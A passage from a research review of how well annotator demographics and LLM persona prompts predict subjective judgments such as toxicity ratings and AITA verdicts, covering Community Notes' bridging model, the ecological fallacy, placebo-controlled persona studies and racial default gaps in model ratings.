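Here μ is a constant for the average rating and iᵤ is the rater's generosity. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. The term iₙ is the note's appeal after accounting for these positions, and X publishes a note only if this term is high enough. The model learns all these values from the ratings alone.

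Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the axis. Everyone at +1 rates a note helpful, and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful. If we ignore a penalty that keeps the estimates small, the model fits these ratings by placing the note at 0.5 on the axis and giving it an appeal of 0. If both sides rate another note helpful, the model places it at 0 and gives it an appeal of 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.40 that Bertani and colleagues use. If 90% of the raters were at +1, the first note would have 90% approval, enough to pass under the old majority rule, but its appeal would still be 0. The algorithm can therefore handle an unbalanced pool without labels for raters' politics.

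However, the axis doesn't identify any group. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that reversing the sign of every position leaves the predictions unchanged, so a positive value can't by itself mean "Republican." Researchers need outside data to interpret the axis. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares the axis with measures of ideology in 13 countries and finds that it captures the main political divide. Without such data, a researcher can't match the raters to a census or find out whether women are underrepresented.

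A single axis also misses other disagreements. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model with two axes to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those closest to the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a model with one axis can't record that people on one side of the second divide found those notes helpful.

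Even with more axes, bridging would select judgments that opposing sides share, whereas post-stratification estimates what a population thinks, including where it disagrees. Bridging therefore tends to discount a minority's view, much as majority voting does. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar effect on X, where notes about four recent elections were less likely to get the cross-party support needed for publication.

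Applying the method to AITA would also require many verdicts from each commenter. Community Notes excludes raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. Hou and colleagues analyzed an average of only seven verdicts per commenter and 3.5 per post. A model that needs no demographics could also use the verdicts of people who never stated their age or gender, but it couldn't estimate how the American public would judge the millionaire.

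## From a group's average to one person's judgment

Weighting annotators by group can correct an estimate when the groups differ on average. Predicting how one commenter would judge a post is harder, because people in the same group also disagree. If 40% of women and 30% of men would condemn the secretive millionaire, a researcher who knows only that a commenter is a woman should still guess that she wouldn't.

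### Robinson's correlations

In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, warned against drawing conclusions about people from statistics about places. Social scientists often did this because they lacked data on individuals. Robinson used the 1930 US census to calculate how strongly illiteracy was correlated with being Black and with being born abroad, both across places and across individuals. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

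| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Race was only weakly correlated with illiteracy among individuals, but the regional figures make it look like an almost perfect predictor. Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as people born in the US (9.9% against 3.1%), but the regional figures suggested the opposite because immigrants tended to live in regions where most other people could read.

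This can happen because a region's totals don't determine who in the region is illiterate. In New England, 76,000 of the 6.7 million people aged ten and over were Black, and 244,000 were illiterate. From those totals alone, the number of illiterate Black New Englanders could have been anything from zero to 76,000, and the census counted 4,000.

This mistake is the original ecological fallacy. NLP researchers risk a version of it when they predict an annotator's judgment from a group's average. Unlike the social scientists Robinson criticized, they usually have labels from individual annotators and can check their predictions against them.

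### A clear gap that predicts little

One common measure is the share of variance that group membership explains, which is the variance between the groups' averages divided by the total variance. For a yes-or-no judgment and two groups of equal size, this is

share = ((a − b) / 2)² / (p × (1 − p))

where a and b are the rates at which the two groups condemn, and p is the overall rate. In the millionaire example, it is 0.05² / (0.35 × 0.65), or 1.1%.

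The table compares this share with a simpler measure, how often a researcher would be right by always guessing the more common answer, first among everyone and then within each group. The first row uses Robinson's census counts, and the other rows are invented.

| Judgment or trait | Rates in the two groups | Variance explained | Correct guesses, ignoring group | Correct guesses, using group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
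| Illiteracy, Black and white Americans | 16.3% and 2.7% | 4.1% | 96% | 96% |
| Condemning the millionaire | 40% and 30% | 1.1% | 65% | 65% |
| Condemning a more divisive poster | 60% and 40% | 4.0% | 50% | 60% |

Black Americans in 1930 were six times as likely as white Americans to be illiterate, but 84% of Black Americans could read, so knowing someone's race wouldn't change the best guess about whether they could. Group membership explains almost the same share of variance in the first and last rows of the table, but it improves the guesses only in the last. Groups can therefore be useful for prediction even when that share is small, although a small share does mean that most of the differences between people lie within groups.

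### How much judgments vary with demographics

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated this share, the variance in ratings explained by annotators' characteristics, for ten datasets on subjective tasks. Their regression gave each text its own baseline, as Hou and colleagues' did. The share ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. The highest came from a toxicity dataset that also recorded annotators' attitudes and media habits, so demographics alone would explain less. The two datasets closest in subject to AITA, both about whether behavior is socially acceptable, gave 9.7% and 0.5%.

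Differences between texts explained up to about 70% of the variance in annotations, and between 25% and 70% remained unexplained. By contrast, personal characteristics and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, report that demographics account for about 8% of the variance in whether annotators labeled tweets as sexist. This figure seems to be a mistake. Their model estimated a variance of 33.72 for differences between tweets, 5.54 for differences between annotators that demographics didn't explain, and 0.30 for language. Logistic regressions like theirs also assume a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29. These numbers give

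(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 92.3%

which is the figure that the paper attributes mainly to tweets. The remaining 8% is just the assumed residual, so it doesn't measure demographics at all. The study does show that annotators differed in lasting ways that their demographics failed to capture. It also found no significant effect of gender or age, although annotators with only a high school education were less likely to call a tweet sexist.

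*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) looked only at disagreement between annotators who rated the same text. In three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of this disagreement. Annotators agreed with each other 63–71% of the time, and pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups differed in their agreement rates by at most 3.1 percentage points.

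### What a small share leaves open

These agreement figures make group differences look smaller than they are. With two groups of equal size, the difference in agreement between same-group and mixed pairs is the square of the gap between the groups' rates. In the millionaire example, same-group pairs agree 55% of the time and mixed pairs 54%, even though the groups' rates are 10 points apart. A 3.1-point difference in agreement would require a gap of nearly 18 points.

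The share of variance also depends on which texts the researcher includes. In one of Hu and Collier's datasets, about social bias, annotators' characteristics explained only 3.1% of the variance, but differences between texts explained 73%. The characteristics therefore explained about 11% of the remaining variance, which comes from annotators disagreeing about the same text. Adding more texts that everyone finds harmless or everyone finds offensive would lower the 3.1% without changing anyone's views.

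A more serious problem is that group differences may be confined to a few texts. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic comments as more toxic than other annotators do. Suppose two equal groups differ by 30 points on the 5% of comments that attack one of them, and not at all on the rest. If judgments are evenly split overall, group membership explains 9% of the variance on those comments. In Hu and Collier's regression, a characteristic has the same effect on every text, so the estimated gap would be the average, 1.5 points, which explains about 0.02% of the variance. The 3.18-point effect of sharing a poster's gender also varies by text, because it depends on the poster's gender as well as the annotator's.

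Finally, demographics can be more useful for predicting a group's average than for predicting a person. Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

error = error in the predicted average + σ² / n

Here σ² is the variance among individuals that demographics can't explain, and n is the number of people whose judgments the researcher averages. Suppose a researcher predicts that women condemn the millionaire at the overall rate of 35%, when their true rate is 40%. This mistake adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the error. For one woman, σ² is 0.24, so the mistake increases the error by 1%. For the average of 80 women, σ² / n is 0.003, so the mistake nearly doubles the error.

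Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the language models they trained to predict offensiveness. Adding demographics slightly lowered accuracy in predicting individuals' judgments, from 58.3% to 58.0% or 56.5%, depending on the method. But it reduced the squared error in the predicted share of all annotators who found a text offensive, from 0.120 to 0.095 or 0.075.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with demographics. Without demographic information, the models tended to exaggerate agreement. They estimated that under 10% of people would be offended by 37% of the texts, when this was true of only 17% of them. With demographics, they made this estimate for about 26% of the texts. Varying an irrelevant detail between annotators might also have made the estimates less extreme.

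### Real groups against shuffled ones

Orlikowski and colleagues tested in 2023 whether demographics improve predictions of individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 annotators had given to 22,360 comments, and compared three models:

1. The baseline used a language model to process each comment, followed by a separate layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels.
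2. The demographic model added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, which all the group's members shared.
3. The shuffled model had the same group layers but assigned annotators to them at random, keeping the groups' sizes.

The shuffled model is needed because extra layers can improve predictions even when the groups are meaningless. The researchers tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately, and found no significant differences between the models. On women's labels, for example, the F1 scores (out of 100) were 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. On men's labels they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

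However, the baseline had already learned from about 17 of each annotator's own labels. The experiment therefore shows that knowing someone's gender adds little when some of their labels are already available, but not that gender is useless without them.

### When a profile works as an ID

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this second possibility in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators gave 147,297 labels to 21,632 texts. The tasks were to rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets.

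They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict each annotator's label from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), from the text and an ID, or from all three. The ID was an arbitrary number that let the model connect labels by the same person. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, adding demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks. Adding an ID improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial further difference. When the annotators were new, neither demographics nor IDs gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. IDs could not have helped here, since IDs that were not in the training data carry no information. But if the model had learned how women or older people tend to judge, demographics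 should have improved its predictions for new annotators in those groups.

The researchers suspected that the model was using demographics to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID like "annotator 72" does. They therefore compared annotators with unique combinations of attributes to those with the most common combinations. Demographics helped most for annotators with unique combinations and gave no consistent or substantial improvement for those with common ones.

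This result also bears on intersectionality, the idea that attributes have different effects in combination. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues suggested that single attributes might be too coarse, because the effect of being a man, for example, may depend on his education. *Beyond Demographics* combined four attributes and still found almost no benefit for new annotators.

But the data may be too sparse to answer the question. In the version of the offensiveness data that Occhipinti and colleagues used, the four attributes have 144 possible combinations, and there are only 251 annotators. When only one or two people share a combination, researchers can hardly distinguish its effect from those people's individual habits.

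### Studies in which demographics helped

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *When the Majority is Wrong*, using the dataset from which Orlikowski and colleagues had drawn their toxicity labels. They measured how far a model's predictions were from each annotator's rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
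| Text and ID | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The survey asked annotators about their experiences online, such as whether they had seen toxic content and whether they considered it a problem.

The poor result for IDs was probably due to the model. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that it handled descriptions in words better than arbitrary numbers, and the jury learning system, which combined IDs with demographics, reduced the error to 0.61 on the same dataset. Demographics may also have helped partly by letting the model recognize individual annotators. The researchers split the data by comment, so the same annotators could appear in both training and testing, and fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator.

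Recognition is unlikely to explain everything, though. A model whose only information about annotators was their race, their social media use and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem also had an error of 0.79, even though an average of 31 annotators shared each combination of answers. Only one of those answers is demographic, however, and no single demographic attribute improved on the text alone. The error was 0.88 with race and 1.0 with gender.

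In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) dispute the 2023 finding by Orlikowski and colleagues. They argue that about 20 labels per annotator are too few to train a separate layer for each person, and that richer combinations of attributes do help. Their best demographic model raised F1 for hate speech from 0.415 to 0.725.

The models in this comparison differ in more than demographic information, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the demographic model on individual ones. The improvement also depended on the text encoder. With two other encoders, it was only about 0.01 for hate speech but still over 0.03 for toxicity. All but one of the 2,316 hate speech annotators appeared in the training data, so the model could have learned to recognize them.

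The best evidence that demographics can help predict new annotators' judgments comes from Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*. They tested hate speech predictions on annotators and comments that were not in the training data, and used shuffled demographics as a control. In a favorable case, real demographics raised the AUC from 64.73 to 66.01, while shuffled ones lowered it slightly. In other cases the gain was close to zero. Across 1,400 splits of the data, demographics tended to help more when annotators disagreed little in the training data but often in the test data, when the training set was larger, and when the model had already seen people with the same combination of attributes.

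The table shows how much of the conflict comes from what each study used for comparison.

| Study | Demographics compared with | Annotators in the test | Gain from demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Text and each annotator's own labels | Familiar | None |
| *Beyond Demographics* | Text | Familiar | Small, mostly for unique profiles |
| *Beyond Demographics* | Text | New | Negligible |
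| Fleisig and colleagues | Text | Often familiar | Error down from 0.88 to 0.79 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Text, trained on majority labels | Mostly familiar for hate speech | 0.01 to 0.31 in F1 for hate speech |
| Cai and Zafarani | Text, and shuffled demographics | New | 0 to 1.28 points of AUC |

Demographics look useless compared with a person's own labels and most useful compared with a model trained on majority opinion. The fairest way to find out whether a model has learned about groups is to test it on annotators it hasn't seen, with shuffled demographics as a control. In those tests, the gains from demographics are small at best.

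### Group averages as a starting point

Even a small group difference is worth using when a researcher knows nothing else about someone. A simple estimate of how often a person condemns posters is

estimate = (k × group rate + number of condemnations) / (k + number of verdicts)

where k is larger when members of the group resemble each other more. If k is 10, the group's average counts as much as ten of the person's own verdicts.

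Suppose women condemn 40% of posters and commenters overall condemn 35%. For a woman with no recorded verdicts, using the women's average raises the estimate from 35% to 40%. If she has given ten verdicts and condemned two posters, using the women's average raises the estimate only from 27.5% to 30%. After 90 verdicts, it changes the estimate by half a percentage point. Group information is therefore most useful for commenters with little or no history, but their demographics are also the hardest to infer from their activity.

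### The ceiling for imputed attributes

These experiments used demographics that annotators reported themselves. Even perfect inference would only reproduce those reports, so inferred demographics couldn't predict anyone's judgments better than the self-reported ones did.

An imperfectly imputed attribute will usually explain less of the variance than the true one. With equal groups and independent error, a predictor whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75 halves the gap between groups, which cuts the share of variance explained to a quarter. In the millionaire example, that share falls from 1.1% to about 0.3%. Even an attribute that explained 10% of the variance would explain only 2.5% after imputation.

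Dependent error is an apparent exception. In the earlier example, where it stretched the 10-point gap to 15, the imputed label explains about 2.5% of the variance, more than twice as much as true gender does. The extra predictive power comes from the activity behind the label, not from gender, so a researcher who only wants to predict verdicts could use that activity directly, without guessing anyone's gender.

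## Does a demographic profile move a simulated judge toward the group?

The models in the last section learned from annotators' labels how people judge. Demographic conditioning skips this training and relies on what a language model already associates with the profile in the prompt. Most of the studies below used self-reported attributes, which are the best case for the method.

A profile can change a model's answers without improving them. Suppose a model condemns the secretive millionaire 50% of the time with no profile, 60% with "woman" in the profile, and 52% with "man". Among real people, 40% of women and 30% of men condemn. The two profiles differ by only one word, so the demographic content has an effect. The direction of the difference is also correct, since real women are harsher than real men. But the simulated woman is 20 points away from real women, and the model with no profile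 was only 10 points away.

A researcher therefore has to show that the answers change, that the demographic content causes the change, and that the answers move toward those of the real group. The first can be tested with the model alone, the second requires a control, and the third requires judgments from members of the group.

### Early studies

The first large studies mostly established that adding a profile changes a model's answers. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023), Beck, Schuff and colleagues gave 17 models profiles with up to five attributes and tested them on seven datasets about toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and political stance. In extreme cases, the profile changed more than 80% of a model's labels. For the two best models, accuracy rose by as much as 8 percentage points on some datasets and fell on others. Rewording the instruction while keeping the same profile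 changed up to 35% of one model's labels.

The gains in accuracy are weak evidence that the models had learned anything about the groups. Only two of the datasets came with the annotators' real profiles. For the other five, Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from people who had labeled different texts, and accuracy still rose on some of them, in one case from 58% to 64%. Each result with profiles was also a majority vote over several prompts, while the result without them was a single prediction, so the voting may have raised accuracy. With real profiles, the best model's accuracy at predicting individual annotators' labels rose only from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment.

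Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, compared nine models' ratings with the average ratings of each gender and race in the POPQUORN dataset. Naming a group in the prompt sometimes brought a model's ratings closer to that group's and sometimes moved them further away. On a five-point politeness scale, it moved GPT-4's ratings 0.11 points closer to those of Asian annotators but 0.13 points further from those of Black annotators.

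Refusals make some of the apparent successes harder to interpret. Naming the group in the prompt brought GPT-3.5's offensiveness ratings closer to those of Black annotators, but the model gave no valid answer to 71% of those prompts, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. The improvement therefore applies only to the minority of texts that the model rated.

### Zodiac signs and house numbers

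A model's answers might also change just because the prompt contains more text. Researchers can test for this with placebo attributes, irrelevant details that replace the demographics in a profile. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again using POPQUORN. The demographic prompts gave a real annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education, while the placebo prompts gave a random height, zodiac sign, house number, favorite color and thing the person enjoys.

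The table shows the average absolute difference, on a five-point scale, between the ratings the models gave with each kind of profile and those they gave without one. The placebo averages combine the paper's figures for separate attribute values.

| Task and model | Demographic profile | Placebo profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 |
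| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In three of the four rows, the irrelevant details moved the ratings at least as much as the annotator's actual demographics did. A researcher who saw only the first column might easily mistake these changes for a demographic effect.

Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographics influence the models in a structured way, because the size of the change varied between demographic groups but not, in their view, between placebo values. Their best evidence is Claude's politeness ratings, where the change grew fairly steadily with age, from 0.16 for ages 18 to 24 to 0.26 for the oldest group. Other examples are less convincing. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings changed by 0.29 for non-binary profiles, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women, but there were only 124 non-binary profiles, and the change for people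 born under Cancer was also 0.29.

This test can show only whether demographic content matters. It measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it cannot show whether the models moved toward the annotators they were supposed to represent.

### Scoring a simulated judge against a group

Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this movement directly in 2026, using 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text. The other 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants.

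The tasks were three from *Beyond Demographics* (intimacy of tweets, offensiveness of Reddit comments and politeness of emails), all rated on five-point scales. The paper reports 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts by 971 people, although its counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740 judgments. Each profile contained one or two of four attributes (gender, age, race and education). The researchers dropped groups with too few annotators, including non-binary and Hispanic people.

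For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five ratings with the shares of a group's annotators who chose them. Their measure is based on the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two points on the scale costs twice as much as moving them by one. With five ratings, the similarity score is

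s = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄) / 4

where d₁ is the difference between the model and the group in the share of answers at the lowest rating, d₂ is the difference in the share at the lowest two ratings, and so on. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

The paper's example is a Reddit comment attacking laws about what women may do with their bodies. Of the four men who rated it, two chose the second-lowest rating for offensiveness and two chose the middle one. The table compares their ratings with Llama 70B's.

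| Share of answers at or below | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model with a man's profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Model with no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With the man's profile, the differences are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01. They add up to 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Without a profile, they add up to 0.97, and the score is 0.76. The profile therefore raised the model's score for similarity to these men by 0.15.

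For the same text, a woman's profile moved the model closer to the women by one measure and further away by another. Two of the four women who rated the text chose the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. With the profile, the model put 84% of its probability on the lowest rating, and its score rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because it now matched the two women who chose that rating. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the women's average rating was 0.38, and the model's average went from 0.62 without the profile to 0.05 with it, which is further from the women's average.

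When few people have rated a text, the score can also favor a confident guess over an accurate prediction of the group's disagreement. Many of the Black and Asian comparisons rest on a single label. Suppose 60% of a group would choose the lowest rating and 40% the highest. Against one randomly chosen member, a model that predicts exactly this split scores 0.52 on average, while a model that always predicts the lowest rating scores 0.60.

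Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also checked how often a model's most probable rating matched the group's most common rating. For 14 of the 16 groups, a profile either helped on both measures or hurt on both.

### Whose judgments a model gives by default

Even without a profile, a model's ratings resemble some people's more than others'. Across the three tasks combined, the ratings from the models in this study were closest to those of White annotators and annotators with a college degree. They matched men's and women's ratings about equally well. Instruction-tuned models scored 0.047 higher on average for White annotators than for Black annotators, which is equivalent to moving 19% of the answers by one point on the scale.

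Part of this gap comes from the data, because White annotators gave more labels per text. When the researchers used one label per group for each text, the gap shrank, but every instruction-tuned model's labels were still closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators. Sun and colleagues and Schäfer and colleagues found similar racial gaps in earlier models, including closed ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Schäfer and colleagues also found that annotators' demographics explained less than 2% of the variation in how far the models' labels were from the annotators' own, so a model with no profile represents a typical White annotator only slightly better than a typical Black one.

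The default also depends on the task. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to college graduates on politeness, but nine of them were closest to people with a high school education or less on offensiveness. So it would be wrong to describe these models as always simulating a White college graduate.

### What happened when the models got a profile

Adding a profile improved the scores of 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average across all 11. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, for an average effect close to zero. Base models still scored lower than their instruction-tuned counterparts. The gap was 0.077 without a profile, and adding one to the base models closed less than a fifth of it.

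The average for instruction-tuned models combines opposite effects on different groups. Profiles brought the models slightly closer to White annotators and to men, but moved them further from women and from Black and Asian annotators. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where a profile lowered the score by 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. A loss of 0.074 equals moving 30% of the answers one point further from the real group's. On politeness, profiles did not worsen the match for any of these groups.

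A researcher using these models to simulate how Black women judge offensive comments would therefore have done better to leave race and gender out of the prompt. Rewording the profile didn't help. When the prompt was written as an interview in which the annotator introduced themselves, the average effect on instruction-tuned models was negative for all 16 groups.

Instruction tuning seems to cause the uneven effect, since the base versions of the same models moved closer to every group. But instruction tuning includes many kinds of training, such as training to avoid offensive output, and the study can't show which is responsible.

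### A general push and a group difference

A Black annotator's profile moved the instruction-tuned models away from Black annotators' ratings. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than annotators did overall, by 0.052 on the scale from 0 to 1. The profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080, which is the right direction but about 50% too much. This would still have brought the models closer if they had started at the overall average. Instead, their score fell by nearly as much as their ratings rose, which suggests that they had usually rated the comments too high without the profile.

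The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more the model's score fell (correlation −0.93). On politeness, the score tended to rise as the ratings rose (0.75). Without a profile, the models rated the politeness of emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58, so almost any increase was an improvement. Only 5 of the 11 profiles of gender, race or both moved the politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the direction in which a profile shifts ratings is not reliably tied to the group, and that whether the shift helps or hurts depends on where the model started.

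However, the profiles did have some group-specific effects. We can isolate these by subtracting one profile's effect from another's, which cancels any shift the two share. The table shows these differences for the instruction-tuned models, using the paper's average shifts on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Comparison | Offensiveness: real gap | Simulated gap | Politeness: real gap | Simulated gap | Intimacy: real gap | Simulated gap |
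|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.029 | −0.048 | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The simulated gap has the right sign in six of the nine comparisons and is almost exactly the right size in two of those. But a researcher could not tell from the simulated figures alone which comparisons are right. Someone who relied on them would conclude that Black annotators find emails less polite than White annotators do, when the reverse is true, and that women find comments more offensive than men do, when these women and men rated them almost identically. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute such false differences to stereotypes.

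### Personas that judge hate speech

Another test of a simulation is whether simulated groups disagree with each other as much as real ones do. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) applied this test to hate speech with three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B). It compared pairs of groups, such as men and women, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

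Real men and women had a kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.68 for Nemo's simulated men and women, 0.26 for Llama's and 0.14 for Qwen's. Nemo also came close to the human figures for race, religion and sexuality, but not for politics, where its simulated liberals and conservatives had a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.81 for real ones.

Two personas can disagree by the right amount while neither resembles its group, so this result alone doesn't show that Nemo is the best simulator. In another part of the study, Piot and Parapar compared the personas' labels with the human majority's. Nemo's kappas were all slightly below zero, so its personas agreed with the majority no better than chance.

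The study also tested vicarious prompts, in which a persona predicts another group's reaction. For example, one prompt tells the model that it is a man and asks whether women would consider a comment hate speech. For Llama, this raised the kappa with real women's labels from 0.17 to 0.44. When the persona was a woman predicting men's reactions, the kappa with men's labels rose from 0.03 to 0.43. Vicarious prompts gave no consistent benefit for Nemo or Qwen.

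The new wording seems to have mostly made Llama better at recognizing what people in general call hate speech. The prompts that asked about women also raised agreement with the majority of all annotators, from 0.17 to 0.37, and those that asked about men raised it from 0.04 to 0.39. The new wording also made the simulated groups too alike, with a kappa of 0.86 between simulated men and women. Piot and Parapar acknowledge that agreement above the human level may mean that the model understates real differences.

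A more specific test is whether a persona reacts differently to attacks on its own group. Real Black annotators agreed more with everyone else when a comment targeted Black people, by 0.20 in kappa, and gay annotators' agreement rose by 0.21 for comments about gay people. Agreement also rose for Llama's personas, by 0.08 for Black personas and 0.33 for gay personas. The other two models showed little or no such pattern.

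### Identity signaled by a name

A prompt can also suggest an identity without stating it. In *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors*, Giorgi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate five anti-Black posts in the role of 641 simulated annotators. Some prompts stated an attribute, such as "You are female." Others gave only a name common in one group, such as Ethel or Jermaine Washington.

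An earlier study of real annotators found that liberals, women and Black people tend to rate such posts as more offensive. When the prompt stated the attribute, GPT-4o reproduced all three differences. When the prompt used names instead, the gender difference fell from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.28, and race had no significant effect. Names therefore seem to be a poor way to give a model an annotator's demographics.

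The simulation reproduced the direction of the difference but exaggerated its size. The gap between simulated liberals and conservatives was 4.58 standard deviations, so politics explained about four fifths of the variation in the ratings. In the datasets that Hu and Collier analyzed, all the annotators' recorded characteristics together explained at most 10.6%. The exaggeration comes partly from the design, which gave each simulated annotator only one attribute. But many researchers use equally short profiles and risk producing groups whose members all think alike.

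### When profiles improve population estimates

The most favorable recent evidence comes from surveys. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) used six open-weight models to predict answers to four large surveys in the United States and Germany. They gave each simulated respondent five attributes from a real respondent's answers, then compared the overall distribution of simulated answers with the real one. On average, profiles brought the simulated distribution closer to the real one, whichever of six methods the researchers used to choose the attributes.

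Profiles worked better for questions on which people disagreed widely than for those on which nearly everyone agreed. They also worked better when the researchers chose the attributes that correlated most strongly with answers to the question in the survey data. This simple statistical method worked better than asking the language model to choose them. The attributes could include people's other opinions and habits, so the result doesn't show that age, gender and race would be enough. Fröhling and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy dropped significantly when profiles contained only age, gender, race and political ideology.

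Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the profiles' content. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and a model with no profile always answers yes. If random details in the profiles made it answer yes only half the time, its distribution of answers would match people's exactly, but it would predict individuals' answers no better than chance. On a question that 95% of people answer the same way, the same random variation would make the distribution less accurate. Random variation would therefore also help most on divisive questions.

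The study had no placebo profiles to rule this out. One of its six methods came fairly close to a placebo, because it used the same five attributes for every question in a survey, relevant or not. Those profiles also did better than no profile, which suggests that variety accounts for part of the gain, although the five attributes may have been informative about some questions.

Results may also differ between surveys and annotation. Fröhling and colleagues note that in earlier annotation studies, models reproduced human labels better when annotators agreed, which is the opposite of their own finding. It is therefore unclear whether profiles would be more useful for AITA threads that divide commenters evenly or for those that nearly all commenters judge alike.

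### Which models the evidence covers

The three studies from 2026 used only open-weight models, none with more than 70 billion parameters. The closed models in the earlier studies, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or before, and current systems are far more capable. A researcher can't tell from these results how today's leading models would respond to a profile.

Among the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, larger ones matched human ratings much better overall (a correlation of 0.85 between the logarithm of size and the score). But across all 23 models, size had almost no relationship with how much a profile helped (0.02). A more capable model may judge texts more as people do in general without representing any better how one group differs from the rest.

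A researcher who wants to use a newer model can test it on a sample of texts that members of the target group have already rated. The test should also run the model with no profile and with placebo attributes. Unless the model's ratings are closest to the group's with the demographic profile, the researcher has no reason to include it.

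## Imputed profiles compared with a person's own history

Most of the profiles in the last section contained self-reported attributes. A researcher who studies AITA usually has to impute those attributes from commenters' activity, and could instead give the model that activity directly. An imputed profile therefore has to work better than no profile and also compare well with the activity it was inferred from.

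In theory, an imputed profile cannot help a model more than the commenter's own history does. Everything the profile contains about that person came from the history, and the model has its general knowledge about women or 30-year-olds either way. In practice, the profile might still help more, because a model may make better use of one clear sentence than of 300 rambling comments.

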